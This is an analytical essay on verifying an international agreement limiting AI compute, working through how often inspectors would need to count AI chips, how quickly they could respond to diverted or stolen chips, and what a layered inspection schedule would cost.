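The steps after the closing can take longer than people expect. Under the 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. If doubts remain, the treaty's Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, and inspectors must get access within 24 hours. The draft sets no deadline for the council's decision. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and would approve inspections by consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory.

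The examples below allow 21 days: 3 for comparing the figures, 5 for clarification, 3 for the council, 1 for access, 2 for the inspection and 7 for cutting the power. Seven days to cut the power is optimistic if nobody knows where the chips are.

### Months, weeks or days

| What the diverter does | Conversion time | Longest workable interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a new model with 5×10^26 operations on 100,000 H100s | 171 days | 150 days |
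| Gives an existing model 10^23 operations of further training on 100 H100s | 36 days | 15 days |
| Does the same further training on 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 8 days |
| Runs a model it already has for four days, on chips already installed | 4 days | None |

The 1,000-chip and 100,000-chip examples include the 26 days for moving the chips and installing them at a prepared site. The 100-chip example allows a week, because 100 chips fit in a container.

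A balance every three months would catch the new training run with about two months to spare. The run would pass the draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations within hours, but the diverter would not have the finished model for months. If each check has only a 50% chance of finding the loss, inspectors need three checks for about an 88% chance of finding it, so the checks can be at most 50 days apart.

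Further training leaves inspectors much less time. They would need a balance every week or two, accurate enough to reveal 100 or 1,000 missing chips. If the diverter could get 1,000 chips running in one week instead of 26 days, the conversion time would fall to ten days. The 21 days of follow-up alone would then exceed the conversion time, however often balances were closed.

No periodic balance is fast enough to catch somebody misusing installed chips to run an existing model. The misuse takes four days and the follow-up takes 21, so inspectors would be 17 days late even with hourly counts. They would also find every chip in its rack, so the counts wouldn't reveal the misuse. An agreement has to prevent this kind of use, or keep inspectors or instruments at the site all the time. Continuous presence would remove the wait between balances but not the time needed for follow-up, so inspectors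 would also need the authority to have the power cut within hours or days.

The draft's complaints procedure is too slow for this. On the draft's own assumptions about chip speed, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10^24 operations in 1.2 days, before the five-day deadline for clarification. The draft relies on stricter rules at declared sites. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must give written approval before any training run above 10^22 operations starts. Operators must also switch off chips wherever the treaty's technical body decides it can't verify their use well enough.

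Expiring licences are another form of prevention. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that perform a fixed number of operations and then stop, or slow down severely, until an authority renews their licence. This works even without an internet connection. If each licence covered 10^20 operations, about three days' work for an H100, then 10,000 stolen chips would stop after a combined 10^24 operations, even if nobody had noticed the theft.

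The thief could still run an existing model for three days. A capable government might also defeat the licence, since Al Ramiah and colleagues rate the tamper resistance of the quickest version, a firmware update, as low. If simply running a model is dangerous, protecting the model may be more useful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests securing a data centre so that nobody can copy the weights out, and then monitoring the centre closely.

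### Larger thefts leave less time

The more chips somebody steals, the sooner they finish. A thief with N H100s needs about 29,000/N days to perform 10^24 operations. Adding 26 days for moving and installation, and subtracting the 21 days of follow-up, gives

longest interval = 5 + 29,000/N days

The interval can therefore be about a month for a theft of 1,200 chips and a week for a theft of 14,500. For each interval, there is a largest theft that inspectors can stop in time and a smallest theft that they can detect, which depends on sigma-MUF. The table compares the two for the hypothetical country with 650,000 chips and a closing error of 1,000 chips. The figures for the smallest detectable theft assume a 95% chance of detection and a 5% false-alarm probability for the whole year.

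| Interval | Smallest sudden theft detected | Largest theft stopped before 10^24 operations | Before 10^25 | Before 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 6,800 | 14,500 | 145,000 | Any |
| Month | 6,400 | 1,200 | 12,000 | 120,000 |
| Quarter | 6,500 | 340 | 3,400 | 34,000 |
| Year | 8,100 | 80 | 800 | 8,000 |

With a ceiling of 10^24, only the weekly national balance works, and only for thefts of 6,800 to 14,500 chips. A monthly balance can reliably detect a theft of 6,400 chips, but the thief would have finished about three weeks before anyone could respond. With a ceiling of 10^25, monthly balances work for thefts of 6,400 to 12,000 chips. Yearly balances narrowly fail even at 10^26.

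Smaller thefts require more accurate counts, which in practice means counting site by site. For larger thefts, a faster response helps more than a shorter interval. Moving and installing the chips takes 26 days, so a weekly balance would be in time for a theft of any size if inspectors and governments could complete every step after the balance closes in 14 days instead of 21.

### What the proposals specify

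The idea of checking chips by random sample goes back at least to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). In that scheme, chips occasionally save the model weights in their memory. The owner keeps a record of each training run, and inspectors check whether the saved weights match it. By examining enough chips, inspectors could tell with high probability whether the owner had carried out a forbidden run in the past few months.

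| Source | What inspectors count or check | Interval | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Register of all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Updated at least every 90 days | None for the 90 days |
| Same draft | Use of chips at declared sites | Continuous | Owners could probably bypass current remote monitoring |
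| Same draft | New chips | Continuous, from production to installation | To prevent unmonitored supply chains |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | A register, and a random sample of the chips on it | Routine inspections; the chapter on locating chips gives no number of days | Continuous monitoring if owners could move and use chips between visits |
| Baker and colleagues | Use of thousands of chips over multiple months | None in the summary | None |
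| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Records of chip production and sales, and sites with powerful chips | "Regular and surprise audits", with no number of days | Surprise visits could reveal hidden or diverted chips |
| Shavit | Saved weights from a random sample of chips | Occasional, looking back over a few months | Saved weights preserve evidence of past runs |

Export controls offer little precedent for a balance interval. The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act, for example, describes its audits or inventories only as "periodic".

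The draft agreement's 90 days is therefore the only routine interval in the table with a number, and the draft describes its numbers as best guesses. The draft comes closer to meeting the interval condition in its plan for finding existing chips. Authorities would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on day 1, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest over two years. The draft calculates that clusters of 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 16 H100-equivalents would need 1.2, 12, 117 and 731 days, respectively, to perform 10^24 operations, so authorities would start monitoring each size of cluster at about the time it could finish a forbidden run. The two-year stage appears to conflict with the draft's main text, which requires countries to register every covered cluster within 120 days.

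The same reasoning would give large sites a much shorter routine interval than small ones, but the 90-day update applies to all sites. This matters less than it might seem, because the draft relies on continuous monitoring to catch violations and uses the register mainly for record-keeping.

### A layered schedule

An inspectorate that doesn't monitor every site continuously could set each site's balance interval according to its size. Suppose the country's 650,000 chips are in 10 sites of 50,000, 40 sites of 3,000 and 300 sites of 100. The country imports its 200,000 chips a year from two packaging plants abroad, where workers join processors to their memory and inspectors can first count finished chips. Each visit takes two inspectors one day, including travel.

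| Where | How often | Visits a year | Inspector-days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 packaging plants | Weekly | 104 | 208 |
| 10 largest sites | Weekly | 520 | 1,040 |
| 40 medium sites | Every two weeks | 1,040 | 2,080 |
| 300 small sites | 25 unannounced visits a month, at random | 300 | 600 |
| Whole country | Yearly reconciliation | None | 500 |
| Total | | 1,964 | 4,428 |

At the packaging plants, inspectors record the serial numbers of finished chips and later check that the same numbers arrive at a declared site.

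At the largest sites, inspectors check 150 random positions each week, which gives them a 95% chance of finding a gap if 1,000 chips are missing. Weekly visits let them respond in time to thefts of up to 14,500 chips. A bigger theft would empty more than a quarter of the racks, and the drop in power use alone should reveal it. At the medium sites, a two-week interval is short enough to respond to thefts of up to 3,200 chips, which covers the theft of every chip at a site.

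The small sites are harder, because a diverter could collect 1,000 chips by emptying ten of them. If every site had one visit a year on a known date, the diverter would choose ten that inspectors had just visited. If inspectors made the same number of visits at random, 25 a month, they would have a 59% chance of reaching at least one of the ten emptied sites in any given month.

Checking positions also works better against slow thefts than separate tests of each week's material unaccounted for (MUF), because a stolen chip's place stays empty. Suppose somebody takes 20 chips a week from a site with 50,000. By the tenth week, when 200 chips are missing, the chance that inspectors have found at least one gap is about 96%. The thief could fill the gaps with broken chips or dummies, so inspectors would have to make some of the sampled chips run a test.

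The visits can't reveal chips that somebody falsely reported as scrapped or that a factory never registered. The yearly reconciliation is meant to catch these losses. Inspectors add up the year's production, deliveries, transfers and certified scrap, compare the result with the stock at all sites, and test the total once. They can also reuse every serial number recorded during the year's visits. If the same number turned up at two sites, either the owner moved the chip without giving notice or somebody copied its number.

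This schedule would produce some false alarms because unrecorded repairs, unlike measurement error, will make chips look missing. If inspectors find a gap that staff can't explain on 1% of visits, there would be about 20 false alarms a year, and at 5% there would be about 98. Repair records would probably settle most of these. If one in ten led to a challenge inspection, there would be between 2 and 10 challenge inspections a year, which is within the draft agreement's limit of 20 in any one country.

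To keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole year to 5%, the inspectorate would have to hold the chance at each visit to about 0.003%. It has little reason to be so strict, because a second look at a rack takes a day, whereas a false alarm at a reprocessing plant might shut the plant down.

If each false alarm takes ten inspector-days to resolve and an inspector works 220 days a year, the whole schedule needs 21 to 25 inspectors. At an assumed $300,000 each, they would cost $6 million to $7.5 million a year. That is less than 0.04% of the value of the country's chips, which would be about $20 billion at the draft agreement's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. Operators would have their own costs and might also object to the number of visits, since 104 inspector-days a year at a large site is about twice the maximum that nuclear agreements allow at a reactor.

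These figures all depend on the assumed site sizes. A country with the same number of chips spread across thousands of small clusters would need many more inspectors.

### Where should the effort go?

Supporters of continuous verification can point out that counting chips doesn't reveal whether they are being misused in their racks. The draft agreement calls for continuous verification at every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. If that meant having one inspector on duty around the clock at each site, each would need about five people. The 350 sites and two packaging plants in the example would need 1,760 inspectors, costing about $530 million a year, or 2.6% of the value of the chips.

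The draft would reduce this burden by moving small clusters into fewer buildings. If the 300 small sites put their 30,000 chips into one hall, 265 inspectors would be enough, at about $80 million a year. Instruments could replace some of the inspectors. The draft cites the IAEA, which uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors worldwide.

Access may be a bigger obstacle than cost. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, international inspections and continuous monitoring would be politically difficult because of the access they require. The draft agreement would let sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence facilities, give foreign inspectors less physical access and rely more on automated methods, even though a rival government would be most likely to suspect those sites.

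Periodic counts with sampling are less intrusive, and governments could start them sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates counting chips by their identifiers as highly feasible within a year and estimates that secure location checks built into chips would take at least two years. The counts are also frequent enough for training runs that last months.

The model weights saved under Shavit's proposal would add evidence of how owners had used their chips, even if inspectors arrived after a run had ended. Shavit assumes an opponent that will break the rules only if it can still appear to follow them. Late detection may deter such an opponent, but it would not stop a government willing to be caught once it had the model.

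Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the outcome depends on undeclared chips. If inspectors can't find hidden sites, they monitor only the computing power that owners choose to show them. The accounting supports this argument, because a chip already hidden at the opening inventory is missing from both the opening and closing stock. It therefore never appears in the MUF, even if inspectors close the balance every day.

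According to the draft agreement, the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the stock. Old chips could therefore still matter even if they soon become a small share of the total. Shavit likewise notes that unmonitored chips set a minimum size for the training runs that inspectors can reliably detect.

Finding these chips would be hard. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a satellite-image classifier, built by Joshua Clymer, that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. They warn that their estimate of what satellites can find rests on this single analysis. They also think nobody could fully rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

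Inspectors could visit the known data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 worldwide with a capacity above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100-equivalents. At two inspector-days each, one round of visits would take 90 to 270 inspectors a year. But a hidden cluster may be somewhere else. The draft agreement suggests checking sites such as aluminium smelters, which use as much power as a large data centre. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents uses no more electricity than a mid-sized commercial customer, of which there are millions. At 20 challenge inspections a year, checking 1,000 suspicious buildings in one country would take 50 years, so inspectors would depend heavily on sales records, intelligence and whistleblowers to narrow the search.

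Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that two had no measures for detecting hidden sites, including one by Al Ramiah and colleagues that Koopmanschap co-wrote. Koopmanschap and Barten don't conclude from this that research should concentrate on detection, because progress there may be harder than on monitoring declared chips or tracking new ones.

There is a good case for inspectors spending much of their time on the opening inventory. An inspectorate that chooses too long an interval can shorten it the following year, but a chip missing from the opening inventory stays out of every later balance until someone finds it. Counts at packaging plants would have to start at the same time as the search for old chips, because the search can't end while new chips are still reaching hidden sites.
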